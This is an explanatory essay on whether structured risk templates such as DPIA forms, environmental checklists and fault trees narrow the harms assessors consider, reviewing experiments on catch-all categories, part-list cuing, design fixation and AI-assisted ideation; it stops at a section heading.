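# Do structured risk templates narrow the harms that assessors imagine?

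## What is a structured risk template, and what would count as narrowing?

A structured risk template is a form, checklist or prescribed procedure that sets out which kinds of harm an assessor should consider and where to record them. Public agencies in California fill one in when they decide whether a building project needs a full environmental study. Organisations in the EU and the UK use templates for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the law requires before they process personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. Chemical engineers have used their own versions for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now publish documents with set risk categories. In November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the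 fundamental rights impact assessment*). From December 2027 those organisations must assess how their use of these systems affects fundamental rights.

An assessor who works through a structured risk template may attend to its list rather than to the project, and so miss a harm that the list's author did not foresee. The list may also remind the assessor of harms they would otherwise have missed. Because the same template could do both, it helps to define what a template consists of and exactly what would have to decrease to count as narrowing.

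### Why organisations use them

One reason is memory. Checklist items mostly record what went wrong before. Two software researchers, Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, describe the items on reviewers' checklists as lessons from earlier inspections. A newcomer does not carry those lessons around, and an expert under time pressure may not recall them. (The same fact feeds the worry, since lessons from past projects are about past projects.)

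The other reasons have less to do with finding harms. Set fields make assessments comparable. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, wants its new form to harmonise how organisations report. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), "predefined fields that prompt complete and structured responses" will also reduce errors and save time, though the announcement gives no measurements of either. Forms also record who is responsible. The *Sample DPIA template* from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ends with a table for the names of the people who approved the safeguards and accepted the remaining risk. Anyone who overrules the data protection officer must explain why. Forms also let outsiders check the work. Under the draft AI questionnaire, organisations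 will have to send their results to a supervising authority, whose staff can spot an empty row more easily than an omission in free text.

Of these reasons, only memory depends on assessors finding more harms with the form than without it. A regulator might reasonably keep a template that didn't help assessors find harms, or even hindered them somewhat, because it produces comparable and signed records.

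### The parts of a form

The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), which the board adopted for public consultation in March 2026, has nearly all the features of templates in other fields. It includes category lists, one of which gives nine signs of high-risk processing, such as large scale, vulnerable people or matched datasets, each with a box to tick. A tenth box, labelled "Other" and followed by a blank line, is a catch-all field for whatever the categories miss.

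But the nine signs are reasons to do an assessment, not harms. The EDPB provides tables with empty rows for the harms, where the assessor enters a threat, how it could come about, where it comes from and what it would do to people. Above one of these tables, the EDPB says assessors should identify "at least" the threats that could lead to illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to data, or loss of data. The assessor then scores the likelihood, severity and overall level of risk, and has space to discuss whether the risk is acceptable.

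The form has two further parts. A scope statement near the front records what the assessment leaves out and why. The sign-off is at the end, where the organisation ticks one of four outcomes, from abandoning the processing to approving it. The scope statement matters because it is the only place on the form where the assessor can record an omission.

### From closed checklists to open questions

Templates differ most in how tightly they prescribe the harms. California's environmental checklist prescribes them tightly. The California Energy Commission's *Environmental Checklist Form* (2025) has 20 topics, from aesthetics to wildfire, and a final group of general findings. Each topic has fixed questions, such as whether the project would create a new source of substantial light or glare, and the agency answers each by ticking one of four columns running from "Potentially Significant Impact"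 to "No Impact". The form has no blank row for a further topic. According to the note at the top, agencies must still consider substantial evidence of impacts that the form does not list, and they may tailor the form. Under a more practical rule for the state's water board, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, the board should write any unlisted type of impact into the checklist itself.

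The Hamburg University of Technology's *Method Checklists / Questionnaires* (2022) recommends closed questions for spotting risks because the answers are simpler to evaluate and lead to concrete results faster. These reasons concern how easily the answers can be processed and leave open whether they contain the right harms.

Guidewords fall somewhere in the middle. A guideword is a general prompt, such as "more" or "reverse", that an assessor applies to each part of a system in turn. Applying "reverse" to a pipe gives backflow, while applying it to a conveyor belt gives a different failure. Engineers use guidewords in HAZOP, the hazard and operability study. The attraction of the method is that engineers can find a failure that nobody had written on any form.

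The ICO's sample form is near the open end. Its box for risks has an instruction to describe the source of each risk and its potential impact on individuals, followed by three columns of scores, but no list of harms. By then, though, the assessor has already read questions that mention children, security flaws and "function creep", the gradual use of data for purposes beyond the original one. A mind map is more open still. The open textbook *investigating and managing uncertainty in occupational health and safety* recommends it over the checklist, partly because people using a mind map cannot simply tick boxes.

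To separate what a form lists from what it leaves out, we can call a harm *listed* if the template names it or clearly prompts for it anywhere, and *unlisted* if it is a real harm in the case at hand and the template does neither. By that rule, function creep is listed on the ICO's form even though the risk box is blank. The rule is harder to apply to guidewords, and a researcher has to settle the doubtful cases before counting anything.

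### Coverage and narrowing

Coverage is the number of real harms an assessor identifies in a case, divided by the number in the reference set, which is the researcher's list of real harms in that case. Porter and Votta used the same kind of measure for software. Their detection rate is the number of faults that a person or team found in a document, divided by the number known to be there. They got the denominators by searching the two test documents themselves, finding 42 faults in one and 26 in the other, rather than by planting faults.

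*Narrowing* occurs when using the template reduces coverage of unlisted harms, whatever happens to total coverage. To measure it, the researcher has to compute coverage separately for listed and unlisted harms. Porter and Votta used a key well suited to this, which recorded for every fault whether each review method made its users responsible for looking for it.

To see why the last clause matters, suppose a project carries 20 real harms, of which the template lists 12 and omits 8. Two equally able assessors review the project, one unaided and the other with the template.

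| Invented example | Unaided | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Listed harms found (of 12) | 5 (42%) | 10 (83%) |
| Unlisted harms found (of 8) | 3 (37.5%) | 1 (12.5%) |
| All harms found (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 11 (55%) |

The template has narrowed the search, because coverage of unlisted harms falls from 3 to 1. Total coverage rises from 8 harms to 11, so anyone who counts only the total will call the template a success and miss the narrowing.

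Which result is better depends on how severe the missed harms are. The template user found five more listed harms and two fewer unlisted ones. If every harm is equally severe, the template user did better. If each unlisted harm is *k* times as severe as a listed one, the unaided assessor's findings score 5 + 3*k* and the template user's score 10 + *k*, which are equal when *k* is 2.5. Above that, the unaided assessor did better, despite three fewer findings. An average severity can also mislead, because one catastrophic harm among the two missed would outweigh the five gained.

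It is unclear whether the harms a template omits tend to be more or less severe than those it lists. People who write templates presumably list the worst harms they know of, which would make the omitted ones milder on average. But people won't have prepared for a harm they have never met, which could make it more severe.

A study that reports only how closely assessments follow their template's categories cannot establish narrowing, because a template can help assessors find more listed harms without making them miss unlisted ones. Suppose the template user had found 10 listed harms and 3 unlisted ones. Unlisted harms would then make up 3 of 13 findings (23%), against 3 of 8 (37.5%) for the unaided assessor. The template user's document would look much more like the form, even though both assessors found 3 unlisted harms.

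The reference set can also mislead. If the experts who compile it use the same template, they may leave out the same harms as the assessors, and the narrowing will not show up. Pooling all the participants' findings avoids dependence on one panel but misses whatever they all missed. Later events provide indisputable harms, but only those that occurred and that someone traced to the project. Coverage also does not count false alarms, so an assessor who lists every imaginable harm will score well.

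### Imagining a harm and writing it down

Assessors could record few unlisted harms for several reasons. They may anchor on the listed categories, starting from them and not moving far enough away. Reading some items may block recall of others that they would have remembered without the list. They may stop when the form is full because they feel the search is complete. The law behind the form may cover only certain harms, leaving assessors with no duty to record others and perhaps nowhere to enter them. The organisation may also have an incentive to write little. In California, for example, a single "Potentially Significant Impact" entry in the final determination obliges the agency to prepare a full environmental impact report.

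Anchoring, blocked recall and early stopping limit which harms assessors think of. Legal scope and incentives can keep harms out of the written assessment even when assessors have thought of them. The two problems need different remedies, since a better prompt will not help an assessor who has thought of a harm but been told by a lawyer to leave it out.

So a blank in a document does not show that nobody thought of the harm. Someone may have raised it but judged it trivial, dealt with it in another file, or lost an argument about it. Porter and Votta measured a small part of this gap between what people notice and what gets recorded. Their reviewers first listed faults alone, then met in teams of three to compile a joint report. Some faults that individuals had listed never reached the team's report. This "meeting loss" averaged 6.7% of all known faults among professional developers and 7.2%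 among students. The researchers suggest that colleagues talked some reviewers out of their findings, and that others forgot theirs or could not reconstruct them. They also suspect that the loss is larger in ordinary work, where the meeting may come a week or two later, instead of a day or two later as in the experiment.

These teams had no legal exposure and no project to protect, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many of an engineer's worries never reach a published assessment. Even the private sheets can miss things that a reviewer noticed but didn't bother to write down. To get closer to what people imagine, researchers need to collect private lists, ask assessors to think aloud as they work, or interview them afterwards.

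### Which comparisons can show an effect

Narrowing is a causal claim, so testing it requires a comparison with what similar people would have found without the template. The cleanest design gives many assessors the same case, randomly assigns them to use the template or a blank page, and compares how well each group covers harms the template doesn't list. The design also needs to account for time, because under a fixed deadline a template might narrow the search simply because filling it in leaves less time to think.

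Another design compares one template with another. Researchers remove a category from the form, give the full version to one group and the cut version to another, and see who finds the harms in the missing category. Experiments with fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways a system can fail, use this design. It holds the harms constant, since the same harm is listed for one group and unlisted for the other, and it shows that the form's content affects what people find. But if the group with the cut version does worse, the reason may be that the full version reminded the other group of those harms. Testing whether the cut version left people worse off than no form at all requires a third group that starts with a blank page.

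Having the same people work both with and without a checklist requires fewer participants, but reading the checklist can affect their later work without it. Porter and Votta assigned teams to methods at random but never moved a team from their most detailed method to a looser one, because they feared that habits from the first round would carry over undetected.

When an accident or scandal reveals a harm that the paperwork omitted, field records cannot show whether the same assessors would have caught it without a template. Comparing organisations that use a template with those that do not is little better when they can choose whether to use one. The EDPB's form, for example, is voluntary for now, and its early adopters may well be the more careful organisations. Where a law makes a form compulsory, new duties, deadlines and penalties often arrive with it, so a before-and-after comparison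 cannot separate the form's effect from theirs.

Trials of new forms can have the same gap. The European Commission has invited organisations to test its draft AI questionnaire on one of their own systems, which should show whether people can fill it in. To learn whether the questionnaire leads assessors to miss harms, the Commission would also need some assessors to examine the same systems without it.

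## Do people notice what a list of failures leaves out?

A catch-all field protects against an incomplete template only if people realize how much might belong in it. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s by removing branches from fault trees and checking whether people's estimates for "all other problems" increase enough to cover what was removed.

### How a fault tree works

Engineers build a fault tree backwards from a single failure. The tree represents the causes of that failure in terms of failures of the system's components (Andrews and Lunt, *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*). The failure goes at the top, the events that could cause it go below, and the causes of those events go below them, down to basic events that the engineer does not break down further. Gates join the levels. The event above an OR gate happens if any event below it happens, while the event above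 an AND gate happens only if all of them do. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) includes a tree for radioactive waste buried in a salt deposit. Its bottom row shows the initiating events, each of which could let groundwater carry radioactivity into the living environment.

An engineer can use a finished fault tree to identify the smallest combinations of component failures that bring the system down, and can calculate the probability of the failure at the top if each basic event has a probability. Suppose any one of three independent faults will stop a machine, and each has a 1% chance of occurring. The chance that the machine stops is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. An engineer who forgot one of the faults would get 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, and the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. Like the categories on a template, the tree's branches give later readers a list of possible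 failures.

### A car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported the classic test in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted by Routledge in 2012). They asked college students about problems that might stop a car from starting and delay a trip by at least a minute. The students saw a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". They then estimated how 100 such delays would divide among the seven branches.

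Two more groups saw pruned trees, each with three named branches and the catch-all. One tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief, and the other lacked the battery, fuel system and other engine problems. Everybody read in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so nobody had reason to think the tree was complete.

Pruning a branch does not stop those failures from happening; it only moves them into the catch-all. With the first pruned tree, the catch-all should therefore receive the share that the full-tree group gave to the three missing branches, plus the share that group gave to "all other problems":

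0.195 (starting system) + 0.144 (ignition) + 0.051 (mischief) + 0.078 (all other) = 0.468

It received 0.140. The table gives the average answers, along with those of a group of car mechanics. Tree A leaves out starting system, ignition and mischief, and tree B leaves out battery, fuel system and other engine problems.

| Average share of failures | Students, full tree | Students, tree A | Students, tree B | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, tree A |
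|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 93 | 29 | 26 | 13 | 16 |
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | – | 0.410 | 0.483 |
| Starting system | 0.195 | – | 0.357 | 0.108 | – |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | – | 0.096 | 0.23 |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | – | 0.343 | 0.248 | – |
| Other engine problems | 0.076 | 0.116 | – | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| Mischief | 0.051 | – | 0.073 | 0.025 | – |
| **All other problems** | **0.078** | **0.140** | **0.227** | **0.060** | **0.215** |
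| What "all other" should have received | | 0.468 | 0.611 | | 0.441 |
| Missing share that reached "all other" | | 16% | 28% | | 41% |

The last row is the growth in the catch-all's share divided by the share of failures that the missing branches had carried. In tree A, the catch-all grew by only 0.062 out of 0.390, or 16%. In tree B, it grew by 0.149 out of 0.533, or 28%. The rest of the missing share went to the branches that students could still see. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 0.264 to 0.432.

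Even the 16% overstates how much the students noticed. Because the answers have to add up to 100, the catch-all would have grown somewhat even if they had forgotten the starting system, ignition and mischief branches altogether. The four remaining categories add up to 0.611 on the full tree. If the students had kept those categories in the same proportions, "all other" would have been 0.078 / 0.611, or 0.128, and the battery 0.432. They gave 0.140 and 0.432, so on average they answered almost as though the missing branches did not exist.

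The researchers got the same result in a second study. They also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged a car less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. The omissions therefore lowered people's estimate of the overall risk as well as distorting how they divided it among causes.

### Did the mechanics do better?

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as "almost as insensitive" as lay people to what the tree left out. That seems too harsh. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics assigned 41% of the missing branches' share to "all other", compared with 16% for the students. If the mechanics had completely forgotten the missing branches, they would have given "all other" about 0.10. They gave it 0.215, so they clearly made some allowance for the missing branches, while the students made almost none.

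Still, the mechanics gave the catch-all less than half of the 0.441 it should have had, in a domain they worked in every day. The groups compared were also small, with 13 and 16 people, and the 1980 account gives averages but no measure of how much individuals differed. Expertise probably helped a good deal but left most of the problem in place, though a larger sample could change the 41% considerably in either direction.

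### Weighing a catch-all and filling it in

The students estimated the catch-all's share of failures, but nobody asked them to write down what it might contain, so these figures don't measure coverage. A student could easily think of a faulty starter motor and still give "all other problems" only ten failures in a hundred, while another could give it forty out of caution without being able to name one. The experiment shows that people give unlisted failures too little weight, which matters a great deal for someone deciding whether a list is good enough to stop at. It doesn't show whether the list makes unlisted failures harder to think of, which psychologists have studied through experiments on idea generation.

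The full tree may not be the right standard, because the 0.468 comes from other students' estimates, not garage records. The full tree may have led those students to exaggerate the starting system and ignition, which would put the pruned-tree groups nearer the truth. But the two pruned-tree groups cannot both have been right. The first attributed 0.857 of all failures to the battery, fuel system and engine, and the second attributed 0.773 to the starting system, ignition and mischief. These are separate sets of causes, so their shares cannot total more than 1, yet they total 1.63. Whatever the true figures are, at least one group, and probably both, attributed far too many failures to the branches it was shown.

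The experiment also had no group that worked without a list, so it does not show how people would have divided up the failures without one.

### Why the missing share does not reach the catch-all

The original explanation was availability, the habit of judging something likely when examples of it come easily to mind. A named branch supplies examples, but people have to think of their own for "all other problems".

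In 1988 Dubé-Rioux and Russo repeated the pruning experiment with managers, who also underestimated the catch-all category. Their remedy was to have people generate more causes, which makes more sense if the missing causes did not come to mind than if people thought of them but left them out of the estimate for some other reason.

They might do so for two other reasons. The first is ambiguity. A corroded battery cable could belong under the battery or the starting system, so someone whose tree has no starting-system branch may reasonably file it under the battery. The cable's share then moves to a listed branch, though nobody has forgotten it. The second is credibility. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, and infer that little can be left over.

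Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate the effects of credibility, availability and ambiguity on the shortfall in "all other". They varied how credible the tree's cover story was, had people generate causes of a fault to isolate availability, and had them sort causes into categories to see how much ambiguity contributed. They found that availability was a broad threat to this kind of estimate. Ambiguity added to the problem wherever the tree's designer could not remove it from the causes or the categories. People had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the shortfall to those expectations.

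The result on credibility may not apply to official forms. A cover story in a psychology experiment has much less authority than a regulator's template, which assessors have good reason to believe was written by people who know the field. But availability and ambiguity should arise with any form that has named categories and a row for everything else.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, turned the pattern into a general account of how people judge probability. On their account people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. The judged probability that a hypothesis H is true, rather than an alternative A, is

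P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s stands for support, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. If the evidence for H seems three times as strong as the evidence for A, the person will say 75%.

What matters for catch-alls is the assumption about unpacking. When someone replaces a broad description with a list of the separate cases it covers, support can stay the same or rise, but it should not fall:

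s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ)

Unpacking a description into specific cases may remind people of cases they had not considered, or make cases they already had in mind more salient. For example, people give a higher probability to "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to "homicide", though both cover the same deaths. A description like "all other problems" leaves nearly all of its cases unnamed.

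The theory also gives a better way to read the car experiment. Suppose each branch's share is its support divided by the total support for all branches, and take the students' full-tree averages as units of support, in thousandths. The battery, fuel system and other engine problems then have 533 units between them. For the catch-all on tree A to come out at 0.140 beside those 533, its support must be about 87 units, where the unpacked causes had 468. On tree B the same sum gives about 115 units out of 611. Packing the causes into a catch-all left them with roughly 19% of their support in both cases. So the two groups of students, who looked quite different at 16% and 28%, seem to have discounted the missing causes by the same factor. For the mechanics the figure is about 35%. (All this assumes that support for the visible branches stayed the same when the others disappeared, which nobody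 checked.)

Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the theory's main predictions. Unpacking a hypothesis raised its judged probability, and unpacking the rival hypothesis lowered it. The effect was weaker when people judged frequencies rather than probabilities. The car question asked for a frequency, the number of failures out of 100, so assessors might underestimate "other risks" somewhat more on a form that asks for a probability.

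But unpacking does not always work as the theory predicts. Fischhoff and his co-authors found that varying the amount of detail in each branch of their tree made little difference to the estimates, as long as the branch was named. If adding examples reliably raised support, the more detailed branches should have received higher estimates.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, found a case where unpacking lowered the estimate. They gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions, such as one of a happy eight-year-old called Sarah who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others judged how likely it was that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Across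 the items, the average estimate was 56.2% for the plain version and 57.3% when the question named a typical example, such as tarantulas. It fell to 44.6% when the question named an unlikely example, such as horses, although the plain version already covered that example.

Other students spent a minute studying a list of words that included the example and then judged the plain version. Their answers stayed at about 55% whichever example they had studied, so an example made a difference only when the question named it. If the same holds for forms, an example printed a few pages earlier might have little effect on how much weight an assessor gives to "other risks", but a far-fetched example in that field could make everything else the field covers seem less likely.

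How much this threatens the account of fault trees is debatable. The study had only seven usable items, and the effect was less reliable across items than across students. Hadjichristidis and colleagues themselves suggest that people add up support when they think about frequencies and average it when they judge how well a case fits a description. If so, the original theory should hold up better for a question about cars that won't start, which concerns frequencies, than for the question about Sarah, which concerns fit.

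### A pull towards equal shares

In the original fault-tree work, splitting one branch into two made the same set of problems seem to account for about 30% more failures. Support theory can explain this as unpacking. A rival explanation is that people start by giving every branch an equal share of the failures and then adjust too little.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies in which people's probabilities leaned towards a uniform spread over whatever categories the question set out. The bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, which fits the mechanics' better results, but leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible to it too. Fox and Clemen conclude that earlier explanations of the fault-tree results, including availability and ambiguity, cannot fully account for this bias. In the two studies in *Partition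 priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people's answers still depended on how the question divided up the possibilities, although they could express uncertainty by giving a lower and an upper bound instead of a single figure.

This would mean that the number of rows in a template matters as well as their content. A form with nine rows for privacy and one for everything else would push assessors towards treating privacy as nine tenths of the risk before they had thought about the case.

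But a tendency towards equal shares cannot fully explain the car experiment. With four categories, an equal split gives each 0.25. That tendency might draw a student who believed that 0.468 of failures belonged in the catch-all down to 0.25, but hardly past it to 0.140. The 0.468 may itself be too high, because the same tendency would affect the full-tree answers, where four of seven equal branches come to 0.571. Even so, no fixed mixture of equal shares and a stable belief brings the catch-all on tree A below about 0.20. The students do seem to have failed to consider some of the missing causes.

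The best recent evidence on equal shares is a replication of studies by Fox and Rottenstreich, which varied the wording of questions instead of the branches. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, recruited 603 Americans online after reviewers for Peer Community in Registered Reports (2025) had accepted their plan. They asked half the participants how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, and the other half how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The median answers were about 24% and 15%, respectively. For a question about a job applicant, they were 70% and 50%. There was no clear difference on a third question, about whether one company's shares would rise the most of the 30 in a stock index.

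Ding and Feldman call this a mostly successful replication, with weaker effects than in the original. On the weather question, the two groups' averages differed by a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with an estimated 0.55 in the original studies. The effect looks real but modest, and it varies with the question.

They also tested whether the wording would change what people chose to do. Participants could take a guaranteed $10 or a gamble that paid $50 if IBM's shares rose the most that day. In the original study, 23% took the gamble under the two-way wording and 11% under the many-way wording. In the replication, 21% and 24% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gamble was a poor test of whether distorted estimates distort decisions, because it was about share prices, the one topic where the wording had not shifted people's estimates.

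## Do listed examples block new ideas or prompt them?

An assessor who assigns a large share of the risk to "all other problems" still has to name some of those problems. The items already on the form might block other ideas or prompt them. Experiments on memory and design have found both effects.

### Hints that hurt recall

In 1968 the psychologist Slamecka had people study a list of words and then try to recall it. Some people saw half the words again as hints, and they remembered fewer of the remaining words than people who had no hints. Psychologists call this effect *part-list cuing*.

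Pepe, Moyer and colleagues (2023), in *Deceitful Hints*, combined the experiments that followed. In 47 samples that compared separate groups (2,574 people in all), hints lowered recall by 0.55 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a normal curve, about 71% of people without hints would recall more than the average person with them. This measure suits the question of narrowing because it counts only words that were not given as hints. As few as four hints could cause the effect, and adding more made no clear difference. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because in experiments that tested the same people with and without hints, the average was 0.45 in published samples and 0.18 in 13 unpublished ones.

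But assessors draw on knowledge built up over years, not a list they read five minutes ago, so hints might impair their recall less or not at all. The impairment shrank as the gap between studying a list and recalling it grew, and after half an hour or more the hints sometimes helped. Pepe and colleagues report that tests of general knowledge also gave mixed results. Foos and Clark found that hints hurt people's recall of celebrities but not of US states, while Rhodes and Castel found that they did hurt recall of states. Kelley and Parihar tested topics from zodiac signs to Pixar films and found that hints hurt recall for some and helped it for others.

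In one study by Watkins and Allender, hints impaired recall only when they came from the same category as the items people were trying to remember. If thinking of harms works the same way, a list of privacy harms would make it harder to think of other privacy harms, but not of physical injuries.

### Designs that copy the example

Imagining what could go wrong with a new project takes some invention as well as memory, so design tasks may be a closer match. Jansson and Smith (1991) gave participants design problems and showed half the participants a picture of an example solution. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006) reports that this group's designs included features of the example unusually often. The effect appeared on all four problems and with experienced designers, and people even copied plainly flawed features. This tendency is called *design fixation*.

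In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010) tested 31 people at a design research workshop, most of them engineering academics. They had 45 minutes to think of ways to shell peanuts in places without electricity. Twelve saw an example, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells without separating the nuts from them. These twelve produced fewer ideas than the nine who saw no example, reused more of its features, and only partly noticed its influence.

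Another ten people saw the same example along with a list of possible energy sources, analogies and a few other aids. They copied less and tried more kinds of energy than the people who saw only the example, though in groups this small both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.08 and 0.09). A list of energy sources is much like the headings on a form, so examples and headings may have opposite effects.

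*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, and more of their ideas resembled the examples. But their ideas were also more novel, and those who copied more tended to produce better solutions. The gains in novelty and quality were larger when the examples were few and uncommon. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example can lead people to search one remote area deeply instead of moving between areas. These averages call for some caution because *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 experiments with a similar approach, found that methods and results varied greatly.

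A designer can benefit from more novel ideas even if they span fewer categories. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) points out that success in product development depends on the best idea, and that a company can discard the poor ones. But a risk assessor cannot make up for missing ten harms by finding one obscure one. For coverage, the drop in the number of categories therefore matters more than the gain in novelty.

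### Using up the obvious ideas

The drop in categories could also occur without the examples blocking anyone's thinking. If the examples include the ideas that most people would think of first, people who see them have fewer easy ideas left to add, so their own lists look narrower.

Perttula and Liikkanen gave 16 engineering students 20 minutes to invent devices that water house plants while the owners are away. Half the students saw four varied examples first. The researchers broke each design into parts, such as the water source and the way of regulating the flow, and sorted the parts into categories. Students who saw the examples covered 12.9 categories on average, and the others covered 13.0. Only 6.0 of the 12.9 were absent from the examples. Perttula and Liikkanen compare that 6.0 with the other group's 13.0 and conclude that students who saw examples explored about half as many new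 categories.

That comparison is uneven, because the control group's 13.0 includes categories that were also in the examples, while the other group's 6.0 excludes them. The students who saw examples covered 6.9 of the examples' categories (12.9 − 6.0). If the control group covered about as many, it had 6.1 categories that were not in the examples, against 6.0 for the other group. This assumption is reasonable, since the two groups did not differ clearly in how often they used any of the examples' categories. If it holds, the examples caused little or no narrowing.

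Comparing the harms assessors add to a form with everything their colleagues write on a blank page would be lopsided in the same way.

The students thought aloud as they worked, and their comments also showed the examples prompting ideas. Of the 47 solutions in that group that were new to the session, 13 came just after the student mentioned an example.

Using up the obvious ideas cannot explain everything, though, because it predicts no extra copying, and the academics who saw the peanut press did copy it. Perttula and Liikkanen suggest that their students may have avoided copying because they saw several different designs and were told not to replicate them. Most templates are more like the four varied examples than the single press, which is mildly reassuring.

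### What people miss on a blank page

Most of these experiments treat people without examples as free to think of anything. A study of about 120 students, summarised in the University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (2020), casts doubt on this. Half the students saw an example of a spill-proof coffee cup or a car-mounted bicycle rack, and the other half began with a design of their own. All of them then brainstormed for 30 minutes. Students who started from their own design produced more concepts, but those concepts resembled their first idea more closely than the other students' concepts resembled the example. Some of that similarity is to be expected, since one person's ideas tend to be alike, but the students without an example still did not explore the possible designs evenly.

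People working unaided also leave out a great deal of what they know. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list what mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme. The students then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a master list of 28 and matched these to their own lists. On average, the 62 who completed the task properly had thought of 6.0 of the objectives they ticked and missed 7.6. One in ten had missed the objective they later ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five.

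More time did not solve the problem. In another of the studies, 28 students who were choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, and they still missed an average of 7.9 of the 14.8 that they later ticked. They rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had thought of. They gave only 2.9 to a bogus objective that the researchers had slipped in, which suggests that they were not just ticking anything that sounded sensible.

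So a good list can remind people of a lot that they know but fail to think of. These studies provide much less evidence about unlisted items. Before seeing the researchers' list, the MBA students had also written down an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on it, but nobody tested whether they would have thought of as many after seeing it.

### Examples or headings

A follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), reports an experiment that comes close to testing a form. MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a programme on one of three versions of a page. One version had only blank lines. Another began with four examples (school reputation, core marketing quality, school ranking and faculty reputation). The third had five headings (professional benefits, professional costs, personal benefits, personal costs and "other").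 The students then went through a master list as before, and 158 of them completed every stage correctly.

| Average per student | Blank lines | Four examples | Five headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives listed | 9.2 | 10.45 (adjusted) | 12.7 |
| Relevant objectives missed | 7.9 | 10.8 | 7.9 |

The examples seem to have hindered the students. Those who saw them missed about three more objectives than those who started with a blank page. After Bond and colleagues adjusted for the four objectives supplied as examples, any excess in the number they listed over the other group could be due to chance. Three of the four examples were about reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might have worked better.

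The size of the harm is uncertain because the matching step may have exaggerated it. Any students who did not count the four printed objectives as their own would have left them unmatched, and those objectives would have appeared as missed. The blank-page group thought of 2.24 of those four, so this could explain up to 2.24 of the 2.9 extra omissions. Bond and colleagues adjusted the number of objectives listed to account for the printed examples, but they report no such adjustment to the number missed.

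Students given headings wrote the longest lists, but the headings did not reduce the number of omissions. Bond and colleagues conclude that headings made the students' lists more specific but not more complete. A longer risk register may likewise cover no more of the real harms.

The sizes of the laboratory effects are a poor guide to practice, because choosing a business school differs from assessing a project. The students were the authority on what mattered to them and already knew everything they needed. An assessor can miss a harm because they have never heard of it, and a memory prompt will not help with that. Assessors may also work in teams, over weeks, with the project's documents in front of them, which gives them more chances to get past their first ideas than a student alone with a questionnaire. The difference between examples and headings seems more likely to carry over to practice,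 since assessors also fill in pages that contain one or the other.

### Suggestions from AI

A chatbot can supply examples made for the case at hand, whereas a printed form gives everyone the same ones. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI produced work that was somewhat more creative than that of people without it, by 0.27 standard deviations, but their ideas were much less diverse, by 0.86 standard deviations. The studies used models from early 2025 or earlier. Terwiesch and colleagues have since found that newer models on their own produce more varied product ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's.

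Whether AI reduces the variety of ideas depends on what it does. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), writers composed metaphors with or without help. Their work became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but not when it refined ideas they already had. The experiments in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared an AI that asked questions with one that made suggestions. After answering questions, people had more diverse ideas than they had started with. Suggestions narrowed people's ideas when they were finding new uses for an everyday object, but not when they were inventing products.

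Similar wording can also hide different thinking. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science website. The code's wording had become more alike, but he found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged. Stock phrases in a set of risk assessments are likewise weak evidence that the assessors considered the same harms.

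Most of this research measures how similar people's ideas are, not how many harms each person finds. Suppose two assessors working separately each find 8 of a project's 20 harms, and 3 of these are the same. Together they have found 13. With AI suggestions each might find 10, but if 8 are the same, together they have found only 12. A shared template could similarly improve each assessment while leaving a whole industry with the same gaps.

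## Does the design of a form change what professionals find?

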